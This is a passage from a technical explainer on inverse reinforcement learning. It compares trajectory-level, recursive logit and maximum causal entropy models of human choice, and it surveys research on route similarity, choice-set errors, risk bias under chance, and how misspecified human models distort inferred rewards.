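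The trajectory-level model improves matched distance over optimal continuation by only 1.5 percentage points, but most of that improvement comes from the preferences it infers. Ziebart and colleagues also used the weights learned under optimal continuation to find the route with the highest total reward, which removes label bias from the prediction and raised the match from 77.30% to 77.74%. The trajectory-level model's most likely route is also the one with the highest total reward, so the remaining gap of about one point comes from having learned different weights. Some of that gap may be due to the training procedure, since the researchers fitted the trajectory-level model using a limited class of reasonably good routes to save time and avoid loops.

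These results are evidence against the optimal-continuation rule, but not against step-level modelling in general. The researchers treated the road network as deterministic, so a maximum causal entropy model with the same features, routes and training data would have made the same predictions as the trajectory-level model.

### When two routes are nearly the same

Many economists would say the three routes should have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their standard example is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Softmax choice gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It seems more sensible that the commuter would still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

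Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015) apply this reasoning to the same pattern of three routes in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*. In their version, two routes share a road until shortly before the destination. They write that softmax gives each route a probability of 1/3, although one would expect half of travellers to take each of the two initial roads.

The disagreement is partly about how much routes 1 and 2 overlap. If they differ only in the last hundred metres, most drivers would probably see them as one route. If they share a single turning and then cross different parts of the city, there is a better case for counting them separately. The optimal-continuation rule gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both cases, because it depends on where the routes branch and not on how similar they are. Its answer for the near-duplicates is therefore right partly by luck, and may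 be wrong on the drive home, when those routes differ at the start instead of the end.

Closing a road would help show which view is right. If drivers treat all three routes as separate options, closing route 1 sends half of its drivers to route 2 and half to route 3. If they treat routes 1 and 2 as versions of one option, all of route 1's drivers move to route 2. This matters to anyone using an inferred reward to predict the effects of a change to the network.

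Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct the trajectory-level model for similarity directly. They build on a rule from economics in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as going by bus, and then chooses among the options that have it. Their model divides each trajectory's usual weight by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′), summed over all trajectories τ′

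Here R(τ) is the return and s measures how similar two trajectories' features are. The similarity is highest when the features are identical and falls along a bell curve as they become more different. For robot arms and other problems with continuous movement, an integral replaces the sum.

Suppose s is 1 for a route compared with itself and 0 for unrelated routes. If routes 1 and 2 are identical, their sums are 2 and route 3's is 1, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the routes have nothing in common, all three sums are 1 and each route has a probability of 1/3. If the similarity between routes 1 and 2 is 0.5, route 3 has a probability of 43% and the other two have 29% each. The correction can therefore count routes 1 and 2 as one alternative, as two, or as something in between, depending on the features and the width of the bell curve. Bobu and colleagues set the width automatically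 from the spread of the features in a sample of trajectories.

An experiment compared two ways of counting alternatives by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group saw two equally short paths, one on each side, and 47.5% of them chose the left. Another group of 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right that were just as short. Counting every path separately predicts that the share choosing left should fall to 23%. Treating the three paths on the right as near-duplicates predicts that it should stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, significantly different from 23% but not from 47.5%.

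This is good evidence that people don't count similar paths as fully separate options. But with 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the study can't show how strong the correction should be. It also can't distinguish a correction for similarity from a choice made in steps, because someone who first decided to go right and then picked a path on that side would produce the same pattern. People also tended to favour one of the paths on the right, which neither model predicted.

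Similarity also changes how much an observer learns from each demonstration. When a demonstration has many close neighbours, they all add to the ordinary model's denominator, which lowers the demonstration's probability and makes it weaker evidence than it should be. A demonstration with few neighbours has too much influence. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each type of demonstrator, the corrected model inferred rewards better when the demonstrator followed the corrected rule, and the ordinary model did better when the demonstrator made ordinary softmax choices. Neither model is therefore a safe default for an observer who doesn't know how people choose.

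Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. An observer compares each demonstration with a sample of the arm's possible movements, and a different sample can lead to a different conclusion. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the corrected model's conclusions from a single demonstration varied less than the ordinary model's if the sample had 10 to 100 movements. With 300 or more, the two models were about equally consistent. When the researchers combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so these tests measured consistency, not accuracy.

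On public transport, overlap may even make routes more attractive. Dixit, Cats and colleagues analysed smart-card data from Amsterdam and found that travellers valued overlap between routes positively under several definitions of overlap. This may be because overlapping routes let passengers change plans if a service is late. A correction that always reduces the probability of similar routes would not capture this preference.

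### Choosing road by road without listing routes

Transport researchers developed the maximum entropy model independently, as a way to avoid listing routes. In *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) modelled a traveller who chooses the next road at each junction. They showed that this sequence of choices is equivalent to a single softmax choice among infinitely many routes, and applied the model to a network with more than 7,000 roads. The model is called recursive logit ("logit" is the economists' name for softmax choice). *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) describes it as a special case of dynamic discrete choice, the family that includes Rust's bus-engine model.

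Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019) say in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* that recursive logit is equivalent to the model Ziebart and colleagues fitted to the taxi drivers, except in how it computes the values. Each total in the backward pass is a weighted sum of the next states' totals, so the totals satisfy a set of linear equations. Recursive logit solves these equations exactly, whereas Ziebart and colleagues approximated the solution.

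Zimmermann and Frejinger use a small network with four routes as an example. Adding a road back towards the start creates infinitely many routes, because a traveller can go round the loop any number of times. The linear equations still have a solution, in which 3% of travellers complete at least one loop and 0.09% complete two or more. Zimmermann and Frejinger reply to critics of recursive models, who object that real travellers don't go in circles, that such routes have very small probabilities in practice.

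Counting every route can cause a more serious problem when the penalty for each road is small. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each with a reward of −0.5, and drivers can keep going indefinitely. Each further junction doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each one by only 0.61, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.21. Z is therefore infinite, and the model gives no probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every reward is negative.

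Recursive logit avoids the list of routes, but it still treats overlapping routes as separate options. Fosgerau and colleagues added a feature that adjusts the value of each road for overlap. Mai and colleagues went further and gave each junction its own noise level μ, the inverse of β:

π(a | s) = exp((r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)) / μ(s))

If μ varies between junctions, the values no longer cancel along a route, because the plus and minus terms are divided by different numbers. In the three-route example, suppose μ stays at 1 at the first junction but is lower at the second. The choice between two equally good routes at the second junction is worth μ log 2, which shrinks as μ falls. Route 3's share is therefore 33% when the second junction's μ is 1, 41% when it is 0.5 and close to 50% when it is near 0. The same formula covers both models' results and everything between them, and μ can be estimated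 from the data.

Mai and colleagues found that, on real trips, this model fitted significantly better than recursive logit and also made better predictions. This is consistent with the taxi study, where counting every route separately did better than a rule based only on the branching. The later result suggests that allowing for overlap between routes does better still.

The extra flexibility makes fitting slower because the equations for the values are no longer linear. For one set of bicycle trips, Zimmermann and Frejinger report that fitting took an hour with recursive logit and two weeks with the more flexible model. Fosgerau, Paulsen and Rasmussen offer a faster model that spreads each traveller's trips over the whole network. Overlap between routes determines which ones replace one another, and fitting requires only linear regression.

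### Alternatives the person never considered

Many route models still use a list of alternative routes. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) says that these models are attractive because they are easy to interpret, but that their estimates can be sensitive to how researchers construct the list.

Zimmermann and Frejinger show that leaving routes off the list can reverse the sign of an estimated preference. They simulated travellers who considered all 15 routes through a small network and disliked travel time, with a true weight of −2.00. They then fitted softmax models with different lists, adding the chosen route whenever it was missing. The estimated weight was −2.15 with all 15 routes and −2.06 with the best 12. With only eight it was +2.00, and with five it was +3.35, which would mean that the travellers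 preferred longer trips.

The sign changed because the missing, slower routes entered the list only when someone took them, so travellers appeared to choose them every time they were available. The fitting procedure failed to converge in both cases, which would warn a careful researcher that something was wrong.

Listing too many routes did no harm in the same network. When the simulated travellers considered only the best 12 routes, a model with all 15 still estimated the weight at −2.04, because the three extra routes were so slow that they had very little probability. The result could be different if the extra routes were good ones that travellers didn't know about.

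Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give an example of this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer one with more peanuts in it. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But the shopper's choice set contained only the flashy packet, so the purchase is not evidence of which packet the shopper would prefer. The same problem arises when a person chooses only among familiar routines.

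To see which mistakes matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths across grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best path from their own choice set, and a robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot then performed than one that knew the person's real choice set. They ran 24 tests of each kind of mistake.

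| Who had the best path in their set | How the two sets were related | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot | Robot's set was part of the person's | 0.04 |
| Person and robot | Robot's set included all of the person's | −0.04 |
| Person and robot | Each had paths the other lacked | −0.001 |
| Robot only | Robot's set included all of the person's | 0.228 |
| Robot only | Each had paths the other lacked | 2.059 |

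The median regret was 0 for every kind of mistake, so the robot's error often made no difference to what it did. The average was 2.059 because a few cases went very badly, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

In cases like these, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person has only two bad paths to choose from and takes the one with slightly less lava. If every other path in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, the person seems to have picked the worst path, and the robot infers that the person prefers longer paths with more lava. This can't happen when the robot's set includes every path the person could have taken and at least one of those was worse than the path they chose.

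Freedman and colleagues prove why the averages of 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign. When the best path is in both the person's set and the robot's, the person chooses it from either one. Swapping the two sets then turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. A wrong choice set can help by making the robot more confident in a conclusion that happens to be true.

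Real choice sets are not random, however. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot's model of the person's options also included a path that avoided the lava altogether but didn't end at the goal. That one extra path made the robot misjudge the person's preferences, with a regret of 0.666.

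Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, which is consistent with the results for the 15 routes. This advice has limits, because the robot's set was too large in both the peanuts and the goal examples. A step-level model doesn't avoid the problem. The turnings at a junction are easy to list, but their Q-values assume that the driver knows about the roads beyond them. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could look for choices that seem implausible given its assumed choice set, and ask the person which options they had considered.

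## What each model assumes when outcomes depend on chance

In a trajectory-level model, the options are complete journeys. A clear run and a jam on the same motorway are therefore separate options, as if the driver could choose whether the motorway is clear. A driver can choose only an action, such as taking the motorway, or a contingency plan, such as taking the motorway and leaving it if it jams.

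The trajectory-level and maximum causal entropy models are identical without chance. With chance, the trajectory-level model needs some way to account for luck. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed multiplying each trajectory's usual weight by the probability of the luck it contains:

P(τ) ≈ exp(return of τ) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … / Z

If the motorway jams one morning in five, a trajectory with a jam gets a fifth of the weight it would otherwise have.

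### A sure reward against a coin flip

Suppose a person can take a sure reward of 2, or flip a fair coin and get 4 for a win and 0 for a loss. Both options have an expected reward of 2. At β = 1, the formula gives:

| Trajectory | Return | Probability of the luck | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | 2 | 1 | 7.39 | 21.0% |
| Flip and win | 4 | 0.5 | 27.30 | 77.6% |
| Flip and lose | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.4% |

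In the maximum causal entropy model, both actions have a Q-value of 2, so the person flips the coin half the time. In the trajectory-level model, the person flips 79% of the time and wins 98% of those flips, which nobody could do with a fair coin.

Under the formula, the possibility of a disastrous outcome also barely changes how often people flip. If losing gives a reward of −100 instead of 0, the expected reward of a flip falls from 2 to −48, but the predicted share of people flipping falls only from 79.0% to 78.7%. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator would practically never flip. Long odds have little effect in the trajectory-level model either. If the coin is replaced with a lottery that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise gives 0, the model predicts that people will choose the lottery over a sure 2 76% of the time, compared with 12% under maximum causal entropy.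 This is because multiplying a weight by a probability p is the same as subtracting log(1/p) from the return, which is only 0.69 for a coin flip and 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance.

This problem gets worse as the demonstrator becomes more reliable. In the original coin flip, the trajectory-level model predicts that people flip 50.5% of the time at β = 0.1 and 96% of the time at β = 2. The maximum causal entropy model predicts 50% at every β.

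An observer who uses the formula to infer rewards makes the opposite error. Suppose a person flips half the time, and the observer knows the sure reward and the value of losing but not the value x of winning. A maximum causal entropy observer sets x/2 equal to 2 and correctly infers that x is 4. A trajectory-level observer solves

0.5eˣ + 0.5 = e²

and gets 2.62. Since the formula exaggerates how attractive gambles are, the observer needs only a small prize to explain why the person takes one. A robot acting on this estimate would value a flip at 1.31 and always turn it down on the person's behalf, although the person is indifferent.

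### Randomness in the person and in the world

A trajectory contains both actions and the states they lead to. Gleave and Toyer show that its entropy therefore has two parts:

trajectory entropy = Σ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σ H(aₜ | sₜ)

where H is the entropy of one variable given the others. The first sum is the transition entropy, which measures how unpredictable the results of actions are. The second is the causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable the person is. Without chance, the transition entropy is zero.

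Suppose the person flips the coin with probability p. The causal entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is highest when p is 1/2. The transition entropy is p log 2, because every flip adds log 2 of uncertainty. Their sum, the trajectory entropy, is highest when p is 2/3, which makes the three trajectories equally likely. Both options have the same expected reward, so someone who maximised expected reward plus trajectory entropy would flip two-thirds of the time, and would favour flipping only because the coin's outcome is random. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend maximising causal entropy alone in environments where outcomes depend on chance.

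The 2008 formula removes this bias by including the transition probabilities. If both sides of the coin gave a reward of 2, the two flipping trajectories would have a combined weight of e², the same as the sure reward, and the formula would predict that people flip half the time. But when the sides give different rewards, the formula has another problem because it lets the coin's odds change.

The formula implicitly values a flip at log(0.5e⁴ + 0.5) = 3.33. Someone who could bend the coin to win 98% of the time would get 3.93 on average. The formula subtracts 0.60 for departing that far from fair odds, which leaves 3.33. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues criticised their earlier approach for this reason, calling it "disconcerting" that the agent seems to incur a penalty to ignore the environment's true randomness.

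### Optimism when control is treated as inference

The same optimism appears in work on how machines should choose actions. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes how to treat this problem as inference. Each step counts as "optimal" with a probability equal to the exponential of its reward, so rewards must be zero or less, which is easy to arrange by subtracting a constant. The method assumes that every step was optimal, then infers which actions were probably taken.

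For the coin flip, subtracting 4 from every reward makes the sure option worth −2, a win 0 and a loss −4. The sure option then counts as optimal with probability 13.5%, a win with probability 100% and a loss with probability 1.8%, so a flip counts as optimal 50.9% of the time. If the person was equally likely to choose either option beforehand, 79% of the optimal cases are flips, and 98% of those flips are wins.

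This is sound reasoning about the past. Someone who learns that things went well should conclude that the person probably flipped and that the coin probably landed well. But a person deciding whether to flip doesn't yet know how things will turn out.

In general, the method gives the recursion

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

whereas maximum causal entropy uses E[V(s′)], the ordinary average. Taking exponentials before averaging lets one very good outcome outweigh several bad ones. Levine explains the result as an agent that can influence the environment's dynamics at a cost, and warns that such policies can lead to disastrous outcomes in practice.

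Levine's correction fixes the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states at their true values, so that only the policy can vary. This produces the maximum causal entropy recursion. On this account, the maximum causal entropy model is the closest match to the trajectory-level distribution among the distributions a person could actually produce.

### Choosing a plan before the luck is known

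A single choice at the start can still make sense when outcomes depend on chance, provided the person chooses among plans. The earlier model in which people choose a policy works this way, because it scores each policy by its expected return. The coin example has only two fixed plans, both with an expected return of 2, so a softmax choice gives each a probability of 50%.

However, choosing among plans differs from choosing step by step with an entropy bonus. Suppose that after the coin lands, the person also picks one of two identical envelopes to receive the money in. A plan that begins with a flip must name an envelope for a win and one for a loss, so there are four such plans and one that takes the sure reward. A softmax choice among these five plans leads to a flip 80% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the choice of envelope adds log 2 to the value of a flip, so the person flips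 67% of the time. Even after fixing the problem with luck, a modeler therefore still has to decide how to count alternatives.

### The case for the trajectory-level formula

The 2008 paper presented the formula as an approximation to a fuller, more careful model. The fuller model treats all chance outcomes as settled in advance by a hidden list of where every action would lead. Given the list, the environment is deterministic, so the ordinary trajectory-level model applies. The fuller model then averages the results over all possible lists.

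In the coin example, a flip would win on one list and lose on the other. The person flips 88% of the time on the first and 12% on the second, which averages to 50%. This agrees with maximum causal entropy, but only because the possible win and loss are the same size. The model still describes someone who sees how the coin will land before deciding, and who wins 88% of flips. If the loss is 100 instead, this person flips 44% of the time and almost always wins when they do.

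The average over every list is usually too hard to compute, so Ziebart and colleagues assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every list. In the coin example, Z is 62.0 on the winning list and 8.4 on the losing one, so the assumption is badly wrong. It would be much more reasonable for a coin that paid 2.1 or 1.9.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a derivation that doesn't need this assumption. It starts from q(τ), the probability of a trajectory's luck alone, and looks for the distribution p that is as close as possible to q while matching the demonstrator's feature counts. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/q(τ)), which is zero when p and q are identical. Using Lagrange multipliers as before gives

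p(τ) = q(τ) exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z

which is the 2008 formula. The derivation also suggests a way of learning the reward from sampled trajectories without a model of the environment, although the paper warns that this method may favour short demonstrations.

This justification is better than the original one, but it still allows distributions in which the coin is unfair, because it keeps p close to the real dynamics without requiring p to obey them. An observer who knows the coin is fair has no reason to consider such distributions. Requiring p to obey the real transition probabilities leads back to maximum causal entropy.

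### What happens with unlucky demonstrators

The same paper tested the formula on simulated demonstrators who behaved optimally in three small environments, two of which had random transitions. The error was the difference in performance under the true reward between an optimal policy and one that was optimal for the learned reward. This error fell in all three environments as the number of demonstrations grew.

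In FrozenLake, a 16-state environment, the error never reached zero. Even an optimal demonstrator reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts. When the researchers removed the failed attempts from the data, the error fell to zero.

The coin example suggests why failures cause trouble. The earlier estimate of 2.62 came from matching how often the person flips. The 2008 algorithm effectively does this, because it uses the formula to work out the person's choices but the real odds to work out what happens next. The newer paper's exact algorithm uses the formula's odds throughout, so it has to match how often the person flips and wins, which is 25% of the time, and it infers a prize of only 1.66. Under the formula, people who want the prize more also win more of their flips, so someone who loses half their flips appears not to want it much.

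The exact algorithm's predictions also don't match the person's choices. With an inferred prize of 1.66, it predicts that the person will flip 30% of the time, but the person flips 50% of the time. Removing the lost flips from the data raises the inferred prize to 2.07, which is still far from 4. Filtering out failures also hides the risks the person was willing to take.

Exact computation can still reduce error substantially. With 50 unfiltered FrozenLake demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55, compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a later version of it. The comparison did not include maximum causal entropy.

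Luck can also mislead a maximum causal entropy observer when data is scarce. Suppose a person flips on 50 of 100 occasions and happens to win 30 times. An observer who matches the number of wins infers a prize of 4.81, while one who looks only at the choices infers 4. The 2008 paper mentions this problem in a footnote and suggests fitting the model first, then running the resulting policy in the environment to get better estimates of the average feature counts.

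The 2010 paper compared the two approaches in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%, depending on the agent. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. This produced elaborate behaviour, such as one fugitive helping the pursuer corner another fugitive whom the pursuer wanted more. For each of six sets of parameters, the researchers trained both models on five 40-step trajectories and used them to predict the agents' actions in a sixth. The maximum causal entropy model consistently predicted these actions better.

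The agents' choices came from optimal policies with randomly chosen time horizons, so neither model had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data. But the comparison measured only how well the models predicted actions, not whether they recovered the agents' preferences.

### People who enjoy taking risks

Some people like to gamble, and their choices can match the trajectory-level formula's predictions. Suppose a person values any gamble at log E[exp(reward)], a standard way to represent a taste for risk. At β = 1, this person flips the coin 79% of the time, the same rate the formula gives.

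An observer who uses the trajectory-level formula to match how often this person flips correctly infers a prize of 4. An observer who uses the maximum causal entropy model infers a prize of 6.65, because under that model only a larger prize can account for so many flips. Each observer is therefore right about one kind of person. However, the trajectory-level observer attributes the same taste for risk to everyone, with no particular reason to expect it.

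An observer can detect the formula's mistake from the record of wins and losses, since even an enthusiastic gambler wins only half the time. Cautious people who flip the coin also win half the time, so the record doesn't show whether someone enjoys risk. The observer could find that out by varying the odds.

| Chance of winning 4 | Expected reward | Value to the risk-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.85 |
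| 50% | 2.0 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.90 |

Someone who cares about expected reward responds equally when the chance of winning rises from 10% to 50% and when it rises from 50% to 90%. A risk-seeker responds much more to the first change. Comparing these responses assumes that the person knows the odds. Someone who flips a coin too often may not be seeking risk, but may falsely believe that the coin favours them. The observer then needs a model that includes false beliefs.

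### When chance hardly matters

The size of this overvaluation depends less on how much randomness a task contains than on how much that randomness changes the return. When β is 1 and an action's return follows a bell curve, the formula overvalues the action by half the variance of the return. With the earlier weight of 0.417 per minute, a road whose travel time has a standard deviation of one minute looks 0.2 minutes faster than it is. With a standard deviation of five minutes, it looks 5.2 minutes faster. Luck that affects every option equally cancels out when the options are compared.

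The formula is therefore fairly safe for tasks such as moving a robot arm through empty space or choosing a route on a map with fixed travel times. The Pittsburgh taxi study treated the roads this way, and so did *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto. Its exact algorithm predicted routes better than the 2008 algorithm or a rule of always taking the shortest path. Neither result shows how the formula performs when outcomes depend on chance.

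On the original commute, where the motorway jams one morning in five, a maximum causal entropy driver with the same weight takes the motorway on 70% of mornings. The trajectory-level driver takes it on 81% of mornings and finds it jammed on only 0.4% of those.

The formula is most misleading when people are avoiding a rare or serious harm. Suppose someone chooses a sure reward 99 times out of 100 over a coin flip worth 4 if they win and −100 if they lose. The size of the loss has almost no effect on the formula's result, so the loss can't account for the refusals. A trajectory-level observer who knows the values of losing and of the sure reward therefore infers that winning is worth about −1.9 to this person.

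## How a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred preferences

In a post on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. They use two models to infer how much the writer cares about finishing. Working gives the writer a reward of −1, and finishing gives an unknown reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. One model assumes the writer chooses optimally apart from softmax noise. The other also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the impatience that led a walker into the donut shop. Both models estimate R and the noise level from one choice per day.

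After the person has waited six days, the noisy-optimal model assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, which would mean the paper isn't worth the work. The model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns this a high probability.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose R is 2.5 and β is 1. A noisy-optimal writer loses almost nothing by waiting a day, so they are about equally likely to work or wait on any day before the last, and would wait six days in a row only 1.6% of the time. A writer with an R of 0 would wait 73% of the time on any given day, and would wait six days in a row 15% of the time. Six days of waiting therefore multiply by about ten the odds that the writer doesn't care.

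Hyperbolic discounting gives a writer who cares about a paper a reason to delay it. Suppose k is 1 per day, the work has a value of −1, and a reward of 2.5 arrives the day after the work. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. A naive planner therefore puts the paper off and makes the same comparison the next day. On the ninth day the writer can no longer delay, and works because 0.25 is more than the zero value of not working.

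When the writer works, the noisy-optimal model's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day, because the model can account for a long wait followed by work only as very noisy choice, which reveals little about R. An assistant relying on this model would have been confident in a wrong estimate on day six and would have known little about R on day nine.

### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

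A method can also infer the wrong preferences by choosing the explanation that best predicts the person's actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict all of them, but two small mistakes about how the person works towards it would lower that observer's accuracy to 98%.

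More detailed data might not solve this problem. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that it would, since people studying for an exam read differently from people who like reading, but they point to a counterexample from language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that ignored this structure and treated text as a chain of words predicted it better. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100.

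The available records may not include later events that would explain a person's actions. A website can log a student's reading but not the exam or internship that follows. Many datasets also contain short snapshots of many people instead of a long record of one. For example, if a candidate's support rises by two percentage points between polls, 2% of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6% may have switched to the candidate and 4% away.

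Other mistakes come from misjudging what people know. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out in general which errors in the model of the person are harmless. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an observer with unlimited data who knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state. The observer finds a reward that would produce this behaviour under the assumed model. The paper then compares this reward with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies,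 and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None (the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right) |
| Softmax with optimal continuation | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong β |
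| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

An observer who only wants to know which option is best can therefore use the softmax model despite many errors. Suppose someone likes restaurant A most, then B, then C, but goes to A 60% of the time, C 25% and B 15%, perhaps because C is on the way home. An observer using the softmax model correctly infers that A is best but wrongly infers that C is better than B. This mistake matters only if A is unavailable and the observer has to choose between B and C for the person.

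These theorems cover only models in which people choose step by step, but they also matter for trajectory-level models, because without chance or discounting a trajectory-level driver behaves exactly like a maximum causal entropy driver, whose most frequent action isn't always the best one. If, in the earlier three-route example, the separate route is worth 0.5 more than each of the two that share a first turning, a trajectory-level driver still takes the shared turning 55% of the time, because it leads to two routes. A softmax observer who assumes optimal continuation infers that the routes beyond the shared turning are better by 0.19. This is the earlier ln 2 error, which is large enough here to make the observer wrong about which route is best.

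None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard, in any environment where actions make a difference. There are exceptions if the observer knows more about the reward. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policy is optimal.

### How a small error can produce a large one

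A pass/fail test of an inferred reward can't separate slight errors from serious ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and can be as high as 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The paper proves that with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however slight, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one will be below 0.5.

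Suppose a person chooses between a payment worth 1,000 now and one worth 1,012 next month. The person's monthly discount factor is 0.99, so the later payment is worth 1,001.88 today. At β = 1, the person chooses to wait 87% of the time. An observer who knows the value of the first payment, but thinks the discount factor is 0.995, infers that the second is worth 1,001.88 / 0.995 = 1,006.9 when it arrives. At the person's real discount factor, a payment of 1,006.9 next month is worth only 996.8 today. An assistant that combined the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would therefore take the money now, against the person's wishes. An error of 0.005 in the discount factor reverses the choice because the person's preference for waiting is small compared with the payments. With larger payments and the same preference, an even smaller error would reverse it.

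Skalse and Abate also consider errors in the predicted behaviour. They prove that if small changes in the reward produce only small changes in behaviour, as in both softmax and maximum causal entropy models, then no limit on the behavioural error, however small, can guarantee an accurate inferred reward. At β = 1, someone who values A above B by 0.002 picks A 50.05% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.95% of the time, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point can reverse the inferred preference. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but someone who cares a great deal and chooses very noisily could produce the same percentages.

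The theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid these cases, provided the true reward isn't one of those ruled out. They leave open whether models with hyperbolic discounting are as sensitive as models with ordinary discounting.

### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual choices, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

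Hong and colleagues' first theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. It shows that for any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs someone who follows the model almost everywhere but is enormously more likely than predicted to take exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like this, since someone who often turns the wheel by 10 degrees would presumably also turn it by 10.01.

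Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least some amount c. Informally, making chocolate more rewarding can't first turn someone away from vanilla and then turn them back. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

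where the average is over the states the person visits. If c is 0.2 and the average divergence is 0.001, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, and halving the divergence halves the limit.

For particular biases, Hong and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the divergence itself. If the model has the wrong discount factor, the bound is proportional to the error, but it also grows as people look further ahead. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.5 for 0.49 gives a bound of 0.16, while mistaking 0.99 for 0.98 gives a bound of 200, which is too large to be useful.

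Skalse and Abate object that the assumptions are too strong. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Skalse and Abate also reject squared distance as the measure of error, because two rewards can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite orders. This explains much of the papers' apparent conflict. If A is slightly better than B but an observer infers that B is better by 0.002, the error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure and as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues' measure suits an observer who wants to know roughly how much things are worth, but, as they acknowledge, it can't guarantee good decisions in a new environment.

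Their experiments support the hopeful view in simple tasks. In one, ten people played a version of the game Lunar Lander in which the landing pad moved, and they tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and used it as the true model of human behaviour. They then shifted the assumed model gradually from near-optimal play towards this network, and the error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model improved. But the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, which left much less room for error than there would be with many unknown preferences.

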